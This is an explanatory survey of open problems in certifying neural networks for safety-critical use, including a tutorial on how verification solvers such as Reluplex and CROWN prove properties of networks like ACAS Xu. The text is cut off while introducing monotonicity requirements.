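# Open problems in certifying machine learning for safety-critical use: verification solvers, expert knowledge, representative data and diverse models

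## What certifying a learned component requires, and the four problems in the way

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the brakes of a car or the flight controls of an airliner. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to accept that it meets the applicable safety rules. This acceptance is called certification, and its form varies by industry. An aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft against published regulations. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the evidence before the authority decides. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a single piece of car equipment needs no certificate, but a new model of car as a whole has to conform to national and international rules. They add that manufacturers voluntarily adopt further industry standards, partly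 for the commercial advantage.

Most of these rules date from a time when people wrote all safety-critical software line by line. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding the people in a photograph, so manufacturers want them in cars, trains and aircraft. To get a network certified, a manufacturer has to show that it is safe enough.

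Certifying one learned component can be very different from certifying another, as two examples show. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft to turn when another comes too close. The existing version looks up its advice in tables of about 2 gigabytes. A set of small neural networks approximates these tables in about 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numerical inputs that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft.

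The other example is a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one such system in unusual detail. SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator that has run only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image.

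### Safety arguments and the V-model

A safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case, is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No car is perfectly safe, and ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) lists what the argument must contain under that standard. Engineers first identify the hazards, meaning the states or events that could lead to a crash, and set a safety goal for each. They break these goals down step by step into requirements for hardware and software, then attach the results of checks and tests as evidence that the product meets them. They must also justify their belief that the list of hazards is complete. An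 assessor can then trace any piece of the software back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

Borg and colleagues found two hazards for SMIRK. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, which they call ghost braking. That can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A detector that reacts to fainter signs of a person will miss fewer pedestrians but usually cause more ghost braking.

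The "stated use" in the definition must also be written down. Engineers call it the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, road type, speed and time of day. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, take their definition from the vehicle engineers' society SAE and stress that any such description stays coarse. Nobody can list every texture, shadow and combination of objects that a camera might see at a single intersection. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's domain as small as they could: rural single-lane asphalt roads, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and no more than one pedestrian. The safety argument for SMIRK was still a large document, even though it doesn't cover driving at night, in rain or in town.

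Developers organise the work behind such an argument with the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of the development process. They work down the left arm from requirements for the whole vehicle to the architecture, then to the design of single software units, and write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the units in combination, then the complete system. At each stage on the right, they test the product against the document they wrote at the same height on the left.

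Engineers verify a product by checking that it meets its requirements, and validate it by checking that those requirements are the right ones for safe use in the real world. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Measuring the miss rate is verification, while deciding whether 7% is low enough is validation. Validation also includes noticing what the requirements leave out. SMIRK's requirements cover only people who are upright, so a detector could pass every verification test and the car could still run over somebody who had fallen in the road.

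### Rigour in proportion to harm

The amount of evidence required depends on what a failure would do. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could avert the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Every requirement derived from a safety goal inherits the goal's level.

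The level determines which methods developers should use. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to types of test, and the standard sets how strongly it recommends each one at each level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives an example from error handling. The standard recommends graceful degradation, in which a faulty system falls back to reduced service, at levels A and B, and strongly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation at A or B about running independent copies of a function in parallel, recommends it at C and strongly recommends it only at D.

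Aviation practice follows the same pattern and adds numbers. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to show that a large aeroplane's systems are safe. Engineers who follow it place each failure condition in one of five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody should expect it to happen even once in the operating life of all aeroplanes of that type.

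In figures, engineers usually take this to mean less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the reasoning. Suppose that all the systems of an aircraft together may cause at most one accident in ten million hours, and that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal one. Each condition then gets a hundredth of the allowance:

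10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The 100 is a round assumption, so the result is not a precise measure of tolerable risk, but it is still a demanding target. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, so manufacturers cannot demonstrate the figure by counting failures in flight. They calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and the way the parts fit together.

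Software does not fit easily into that calculation because its mistakes are present from the first day and it does not wear out like a pump. Engineers therefore rely on a disciplined development process. In aviation, each function gets a Development Assurance Level from E to A, which rises with the severity of its failure, and the higher levels require developers to do more to find their own mistakes. Salay and Czarnecki describe a similar principle for cars, that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. They add that the principle does not centre on measuring the software's error rate. The safety case for ordinary software thus depends heavily on the development methods, and most of that case would be lost for any kind of software on which the methods do not work.

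### Why the usual methods fail for a neural network

Neural networks are this kind of software, and the first difficulty is specifying what they should do. The V-model assumes a complete specification for each component, which engineers refine and check at every stage. Salay and colleagues suspect that no complete specification can exist for recognising a pedestrian. People seem to understand such categories partly through rules and partly through examples, and the rules alone do not cover every case. A partial specification is still possible. For instance, a developer could reject some false detections using the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall.

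Training data cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every possible input, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative and often contains few dangerous cases, because those are rare. Salay and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which developers write a general requirement ("identify pedestrians") and detailed requirements for the data, then check the data against them. Borg and colleagues did this for SMIRK, requiring, for example, that the images show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. This restores part of the left arm of the V, but it does not cover the step from the data to the network's behaviour, because the training program takes that step and nobody writes down what it has done.

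Code review does not help much either. A reviewer of ordinary software looks for faulty logic in the code. The code that runs a neural network is generic, and much the same code could detect pedestrians or traffic cones. The two networks would differ in their weights, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading the weights when the car will brake. Engineers also measure what share of the code their tests have exercised. Delseny and colleagues observe that almost any single image exercises 100% of a network's code, so the measure gives no information about how thorough the tests were.

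Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable when developers lack a specification or cannot interpret the model, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If developers have no specification but can interpret the model, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the model, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods do. ACAS Xu is close to the second case, because the old tables can serve as a kind of specification. The pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but it cannot leave more methods usable than either problem alone.

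These scores give equally recommended methods the same weight, even if one finds many more faults than another. The researchers also used their own judgement to decide which methods still apply to learned components. But an earlier count supports the same conclusion. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for single software units do not apply to learned components at all. One of these is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no meaning for a trained network.

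Even for a component like ACAS Xu, with 97% of the testing methods intact, a passed test proves little. Testers of ordinary software divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups in which any one input would reveal the same fault, and try a few from each. Delseny and colleagues report that it is not clear how to define such classes for a neural network. A network may give the right answer for one image and the wrong answer for another that looks almost identical to a person. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness, and describe how a specially designed patch in a scene can lead a network to overlook a stop sign.

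The number of possible inputs also makes testing harder. SMIRK's camera takes images of 752 by 480 pixels. If each pixel can have any of 16.7 million colours, the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, which cover a tiny share of the possible images. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because nearly all of those images are noise that no camera on a road will record, but the tester still does not know how far around each tested image a good result extends. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, which makes it hard to reuse an old assessment for a new version.

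Engineers have many methods for justifying reliance on hand-written code but usually no error rate for it, while for a learned component they have an error rate, measured on test data, but few such methods. They can't calculate accidents per hour from SMIRK's 7% alone. They also need to know how often people step into the road, whether the detector tends to miss the same person in one image after another, and whether the test images resemble those the camera will capture in use.

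### The gaps in the available methods

*A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) starts from the finding that the methods in ISO 26262 are not sufficient, and sorts the many new methods researchers have proposed by the phase of the life cycle in which developers would use them. For requirements, the survey covers representative data, coverage of driving scenarios, robustness, fault tolerance and new safety metrics. For development, it covers ways to build safety in from the start, for example by having the network output an estimate of its uncertainty. Verification consists mainly of formal checks with solvers. Validation is the search for missing requirements and test cases, first through checks on the data and then through further analysis of the model.

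Schwalbe and Schels concluded that several necessary methods across the phases were missing or too weak. Four of these gaps concern evidence that a safety argument for the pedestrian detector would need.

The first problem is that solvers are not powerful enough. A solver is a program that either proves a property of a network or finds an input that violates it. A property is a precise statement about the network's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For the detector, a solver would have to prove that if the network finds a pedestrian in an image, it still finds that pedestrian after any slight change to the pixels. Researchers have already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks with solvers, but those networks have five inputs, while SMIRK's camera image has over 360,000 pixels.

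Developers also lack good ways to include expert knowledge, which is what people know about the task without learning it from the training data. For the detector, they need to put facts about pedestrians into the network, or into a check around it, in a form that a computer can apply. SMIRK does this on a small scale with hand-written rules that reject physically absurd detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

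Another problem is the representativeness of data, meaning how well a dataset matches the conditions of use. For the detector, someone has to show that the people, roads and light in the images match those in the operational design domain. This takes care even in a simulator, where Borg and colleagues had to work with a catalogue of figures in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

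The remaining gap is in model diversity, the degree to which redundant models fail on different inputs. A manufacturer who installs two detectors as a safeguard would have to show that they do not both miss the same pedestrian. The same issue arises in aviation, where FAA guidance allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and treats several failures together as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

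Schwalbe and Schels named a fifth gap, model introspection with provable guarantees, which means methods for looking inside a network that come with a proof of their accuracy.

A year later Delseny and colleagues published another list. They belonged to a working group of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other companies. Their seven challenges are probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Much of this overlaps with the earlier list. Better solvers would help with both verifiability and robustness, representativeness appears on both lists, and explainability is close to introspection. Delseny and colleagues discuss model diversity under resilience, asking whether engineers can rely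 on several dissimilar learned systems and how they would measure the dissimilarity.

The match between expert knowledge and specifiability is looser. Schwalbe and Schels wanted ways to build existing human knowledge into the development of a network, while Delseny and colleagues were more concerned with finding behaviour that training had added without anyone asking for it. Probabilistic assessment has no direct counterpart among the gaps in the earlier survey. Part of this problem is estimating the probability of failure in operation from a model's performance on a dataset. A target such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to failure in operation.

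## How a solver proves a property of a neural network

To state a property for a solver, a developer writes down an input set and a condition that the output must meet for every input in it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Each of these networks gives a score to five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can keep its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score marks the best advice. One property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input set is a range for each of the five inputs:

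- the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the two headings differ by at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly opposite
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more
- the intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more

The output condition requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score. The input set is infinite, so testing cannot cover all of it.

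Katz and colleagues could write this property because each input has a physical meaning. Nobody can describe a pedestrian as a range of pixel values, so for image networks researchers usually check local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input x if its decision stays the same for every input x′ within a small distance δ of x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ: decision(x′) = decision(x)

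The term ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number. In an image, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to δ, independently of the others. Most classifiers score each class and choose the one with the highest score, so a solver can check the decision as a set of inequalities. If the network classifies x as "pedestrian", the "pedestrian" score must stay above every other class's score throughout the input set.

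A proof of local robustness covers only images close to one image, x. It also does not show that the decision is right, because a network that misses a pedestrian in x and in every similar image is locally robust at x. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which requires any two inputs that differ by at most δ to give outputs that differ by at most ε. To check it, a solver has to analyse two copies of the network together, and they managed this only for small networks.

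### A network small enough to check by hand

Most research on solvers concerns networks made of ReLU units, short for rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, with a constant, to get a number z. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is on when it passes z through and off when it outputs 0. The following network has two of these units, and its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1:

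h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) begins its main example with the same two units. The property to prove here is y ≤ 2.5.

Checking this by hand takes four cases. If both units are on, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, y = x1 + x2, and if only the second is on, y = x1 − x2; both are at most 2. If both units are off, y = 0. The largest possible output is therefore 2, so the property is true.

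The proof worked because the network is a linear formula once the state of every unit is fixed. The difficulty is that the number of cases doubles with each unit that can be on or off, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Only units that are on for some inputs in the set and may be off for others increase the number of cases. Researchers call these units unstable. For example, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 1, and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are always positive, so both units are on for every input and only one case remains.

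### Proofs, counterexamples and failed attacks

Solvers work by looking for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that solvers report "SAT", for satisfiable, when they have found unwanted behaviour, and "UNSAT" when they have ruled it out. These terms can be confusing because UNSAT is the result the developer wants.

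A solver is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A safety argument depends on soundness, because a wrong "proved" result could lead people to deploy a dangerous network. But soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Many useful solvers are sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that when such a solver fails to find a proof, the property may be true or false. In practice, a complete solver can also leave the user without an answer, because it may take longer than anyone will wait.

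Developers also search for counterexamples with attacks. An attack is a program that starts from an input and changes it step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. Attacks are fast, and any counterexample they find disproves the property, but the property may still be false if they find none.

The small network shows how easily this can happen. The property y ≤ 1.99 is false because y can reach 2, but only about 0.25% of possible inputs violate it. A tester who tries 100 random inputs therefore has a 78% chance of finding no violation. An attack that follows the slope of y will succeed from most starting points, but it has no slope to follow if it starts well inside the quarter of the input square where both units are off and y is 0.

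In large networks, attacks get stuck for similar reasons. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as local searches that often miss counterexamples because they settle far from the worst input. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common argument that a model is robust because an attack on it failed. An attack tries only some inputs, while robustness is a claim about all of them.

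A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it once and look at the output. The annual solver competition therefore requires a tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample when tools disagree about a property, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Rounding in computer arithmetic can still make a borderline case hard to settle.

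### Why no fast method is known for every network

Katz and colleagues argued that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that someone with the right hint can confirm a counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Such a method would also solve many other problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their argument turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is 3-SAT, a puzzle with variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues write true as 1, false as 0 and "not B" as 1 − B. A clause with the values q1, q2 and q3 then becomes

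1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast solver for networks would also be a fast solver for these puzzles.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified two flaws in this proof. A network accepts any number between 0 and 1, so the construction has to keep its inputs close to 0 or 1, but the extra units that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose also let an input of 0.5 through. They also used the counterexample itself as the hint, without showing that a false property always has a counterexample short enough to write down.

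Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, so the result stands. Their repair uses the on or off state of every unit as the hint. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, the task of finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently. The problem is therefore easy, meaning solvable in polynomial time, if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, it is hard even for networks with a single layer of units between input and output and only one output.

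NP-completeness concerns the worst case, such as a query about a network built to encode a logic puzzle. The queries that developers care about can be much easier.

### Exact encodings

The most direct way to build a complete solver is to translate the network into a form that an existing general-purpose program accepts. One such form is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. Each ReLU unit becomes the rule "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, else h = 0". To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the small network, the user adds the opposite claim, y > 2.5, and asks the program for values that satisfy all the constraints. The program works through the on and off states, reaches a contradiction in each case and reports UNSAT.

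Mixed-integer programming is the other common form. It extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets a switch a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, the first unit of the small network becomes:

h1 ≥ 0
h1 ≥ x1 + x2
h1 ≤ 2a
h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth lines force h1 = x1 + x2. With a = 0, the first and third force h1 = 0. The program then finds that the largest y satisfying the constraints for both units is 2. Sälzer and Lange point out that this translation needs limits on each z, like the −2 and 2 here, which are sure to exist only if every input has a limited range.

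Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries, all of which had a counterexample, and set a limit of four hours. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none of the queries, and the other two solved two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three within about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases.

Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight. It extends the simplex method, the standard method for linear programs. Reluplex starts with values that may contradict the ReLU rule, for example a unit with input 0 and output 0.5, and repairs these contradictions one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times, so it never has to split most units.

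The comparison may be unfair to mixed-integer programming. Katz and colleagues used the same very large constant for every unit, in place of the 2 in the example above, and loose constants make the search harder. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, but only after computing tight limits for each unit.

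### Bounding the output

A solver can often prove y ≤ 2.5 without finding the exact maximum of y. It only needs a valid upper bound that is no larger than 2.5. It can get one by replacing each unit with an over-approximation, a simpler description that covers everything the unit can do and possibly more. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the over-approximated network satisfies a property, the true network must satisfy it too.

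The simplest version uses intervals. In the small network, x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is valid, but it is too high to prove the property because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent. h1 can only be 2 when x2 is 1, and h2 can only be 2 when x2 is −1, so they can't both be 2 for the same input.

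The triangle relaxation keeps some of that connection. Suppose that a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of the unit is a bent line, flat from l to 0 and then rising to the point where z and h both equal u. The relaxation adds a straight line between the two ends and allows every point in the triangle that results:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

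For the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last line becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding up the two units gives:

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which is how the relaxation improves on the intervals. But 3 is still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved.

If the switch a in the mixed-integer program may take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints for a unit allow exactly the points in its triangle. Loose constants in these constraints weaken the resulting bound. With 1,000 in place of 2, the same calculation gives y ≤ x1 + 1,000, which is useless.

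A solver can hand all the triangles to a linear program, but this becomes slow for large networks. Linear bound propagation, the method used in the calculation above, is faster. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the solver CROWN, which gave its name to a family of such methods, applies it to a network with many layers. CROWN starts from the output and replaces each h with a linear formula in z, and then each z with its formula in the previous layer. It repeats this until only the inputs are left. The largest value of a linear formula over a range of inputs is easy to compute. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors. Wang and colleagues say that CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

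When a unit counts positively towards the output, the solver replaces it with the top edge of the triangle. When it counts negatively, the solver needs a lower bound, and h ≥ αz is valid for any α from 0 to 1. The choice of α matters. Suppose that the output were h1 − h2. The bound would be

(x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − α(x1 − x2)

With α = 1, the largest value is 3. With α = 0, it is 2, which is the true maximum. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the bound by iteratively adjusting each unit's α. Any α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the adjustment cannot make the solver unsound.

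Tuning α does not help with the original output, h1 + h2, because the output adds both units and α does not affect the triangle's top edge. A full linear program also gives 3. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) explains why methods of this kind stop improving. The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single unit (convex means without dents or holes), so refining it cannot improve the bound. The remaining error comes from treating units one at a time, which *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes as disregarding their interdependence. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both units output 1, but each triangle allows 1.5.

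A solver that describes both units together gets the exact answer, 2, but it has to consider all four combinations of on and off. A group of k units has 2ᵏ combinations, so this approach brings back the computation that the relaxation was meant to avoid. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes a compromise that divides each layer into small groups. Shmuel and Katz were more selective, computing joint bounds only for a few units where the ordinary bounds seemed weakest. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, their version of the solver Marabou solved 49% more queries than the standard version and took 17% less time.

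### Branch and bound

Most complete solvers now use branch and bound, which combines bounds that are quick to compute with case splitting. The solver first computes a bound for the whole problem. If that bound does not prove the property, the solver picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. It computes a bound for each branch and splits again only where the property is still unproven. For the small network and y ≤ 2.5, the steps are as follows.

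| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | h1 + h2 | 3 | split on the first unit |
| off | undecided | h2 | 2 | proved |
| on | undecided | x1 + x2 + h2 | 3 | split on the second unit |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| on | on | 2x1 | 2 | proved |

In the second row, h1 is 0, so y equals h2, which the intervals already limit to 2. In the third row, the triangle for the second unit gives

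y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3

so the solver has to split again. The proof ends with three cases instead of the four that a full enumeration needs, because the solver never had to decide the second unit while the first was off.

The reduction is much greater in a larger network. Katz and colleagues proved the property about a head-on intruder for all 42 ACAS Xu networks they checked. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits in total, about 1,240 per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations in each.

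Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, no undecided units remain and every bound is exact. The solver can then find a counterexample if the property is false. For example, if the property were y ≤ 1.9, the branch with both units on would give y = 2x1, which has a maximum of 2 at x1 = 1. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is in this branch and violates the property.

Combining splits with linear bound propagation took some further work. A split adds a constraint, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 when the first unit is off, and plain CROWN has no way to use it. Wang and colleagues solved this with an extra adjustable number, β, for each split. Suppose that a solver needs an upper bound on 2x1 + x2 in this branch. Over the whole input square the answer is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, but that point violates the constraint. Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this branch, subtracting β(x1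 + x2) can only raise the value, as long as β is not negative:

2x1 + x2 ≤ 2x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x1, so the bound falls from 3 to 1, which is exact. The solver adjusts β the same way as α. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that use linear programs.

The order of the splits affects the running time too. Besides tightening a bound, a split can also determine the states of other units. If the small network had a third unit with the input x1 + x2 + 1, switching the first unit on would force the third on as well. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) collect such implications before and during the search, and use them to discard impossible combinations without computing bounds. With this addition, two leading solvers proved up to 34% more properties.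 Li and colleagues' solver also searches each branch for counterexamples, which are real inputs with bad outputs, and can stop as soon as it finds one.

### What makes a query hard

The difficulty of a query depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. If no unit is undecided, the query is one linear program, however many units and inputs the network has. Each undecided unit can double the work, but often does not. Katz and colleagues observed that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units in an ACAS Xu network, the tighter bounds often decided all the others. A property is also harder to prove when its margin is smaller. In the small network, intervals alone prove y ≤ 4 and the triangle proves y ≤ 3, but y ≤ 2.5 requires splitting.

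A larger input set usually means more undecided units and looser bounds. Katz and colleagues measured the effect by checking local robustness around the same point with larger and larger distances δ. At one point, where the network was robust throughout, the times were:

| δ | Time to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
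| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

A tenfold increase in δ made the proof more than 2,000 times slower. These times come from a single point and an early solver, but the properties of ACAS Xu show the same pattern. The head-on property, which covers narrow input ranges, took about 11 minutes per network on average. Another property, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, covered every direction and heading and distances from 0 to 60,760 feet. Reluplex ran out of time on the one network to which that property applied.

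A query with more inputs is harder partly because small changes add up. If a unit sums 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, and each pixel may change by 0.01, the unit's input can move by 1 in either direction, which may be enough to make the unit undecided. With five inputs and the same weights, it could move by only 0.005.

Instead of splitting units, a solver can cut the input set into smaller boxes and prove the property for each. This shortcut is practical only when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 360,960 pixels in SMIRK's camera image would give a number of boxes with more than 100,000 digits.

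The shortcut still works if a few numbers describe all the changes being considered. Singh and colleagues proved that a network's decision stays the same when someone rotates an image of a digit. Although the image has 784 pixels, a single angle describes the rotation, so they could divide the range of angles into small intervals and prove the result for each interval separately.

Some operations other than ReLU are also made of straight pieces, so a solver can split them into cases. Max pooling, for example, outputs the largest of several numbers, and the solver considers one case for each number that might be the largest. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and no finite number of splits turns it into straight lines, so Singh and colleagues enclose it between two lines. For inputs between −2 and 2, their lines allow any output from about 0.33 to 0.67 at an input of 0,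 where the true value is 0.5. Narrower input ranges reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can branch on general nonlinear operations as well as ReLU units, and can compute bounds for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Some error remains in every branch that contains a curve, so a solver of this kind may never finish if the true maximum equals the limit the property allows.

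## Turning expert knowledge into requirements that can be checked

A solver can only check a property that somebody has written down, and writing a useful one requires knowing what safe behaviour is. Pilots, traffic engineers and accident investigators know a lot about safe behaviour that no training set contains.

| Kind of knowledge | Example for ACAS Xu | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
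| Physical laws | Two aircraft flying straight at each other close the gap at the sum of their speeds | A pedestrian cannot float above the road |
| Flight or traffic rules | Two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right | Pedestrians should cross at crossings |
| Causal and monotonic relations | A nearer intruder is never less urgent | Thicker fog never makes a person easier to see |
| Ontologies | Intruders include airliners, gliders and drones | People walk, use wheelchairs and push bicycles |
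| Records of past failures | Reports of near misses | Crash investigations |

A relation is monotonic if one quantity only rises, or only falls, as another rises. An ontology is an organised list of the things that can occur and how they relate. Developers can use it as a checklist for their data, but showing that a dataset covers the list is a separate task.

Some of this knowledge is more reliable than the rest, because physical laws have no exceptions but people often break traffic rules.

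Developers can use expert knowledge in two ways. They can write it as a requirement and check the finished network against it, which produces evidence that an assessor can inspect. They can also use it to shape the network, for example by penalising, during training, outputs that break a rule. The finished network may still break the rule, so they have to check it anyway.

### Rules for ACAS Xu

Any pilot would accept the rule "do not give the all-clear when another aircraft is coming straight at you". Katz and colleagues turned it into their head-on property by choosing a range of numbers for each phrase. "Straight at you", for example, became limits on the bearing and on the two headings. Since the lowest score marks the best advice, the requirement is:

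if all five inputs lie in their ranges, then score("clear of conflict") > the lowest score among the four turns

*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the first four standard ACAS Xu properties in the same form.

The formula is much narrower than the pilot's rule. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet away, and the minimum speeds of the two aircraft add up to 1,940 feet per second, so the time left before they meet is at most

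1,800 ÷ 1,940 ≈ 0.93 seconds

A warning is useful much earlier than that, but the proof does not cover those earlier moments, so developers would need further properties for them. Even a full set of such properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because separation also depends on how the aircraft turn and on the advice they get over the following seconds.

A network may also fail to satisfy a clear rule. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three solvers settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries and found counterexamples to 47 of them. Some of these violations may be harmless. For instance, the first property only limits the score for "clear of conflict", and a network can exceed that limit without changing its advice.

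### Comparing two situations with VNN-LIB 2.0

Geometry supports the rule that a nearer intruder is never less urgent. If neither aircraft turns and all else stays the same, halving the distance between them halves both the time until they are closest and the gap between them at that moment. So moving the intruder further away should never worsen the score for "clear of conflict".

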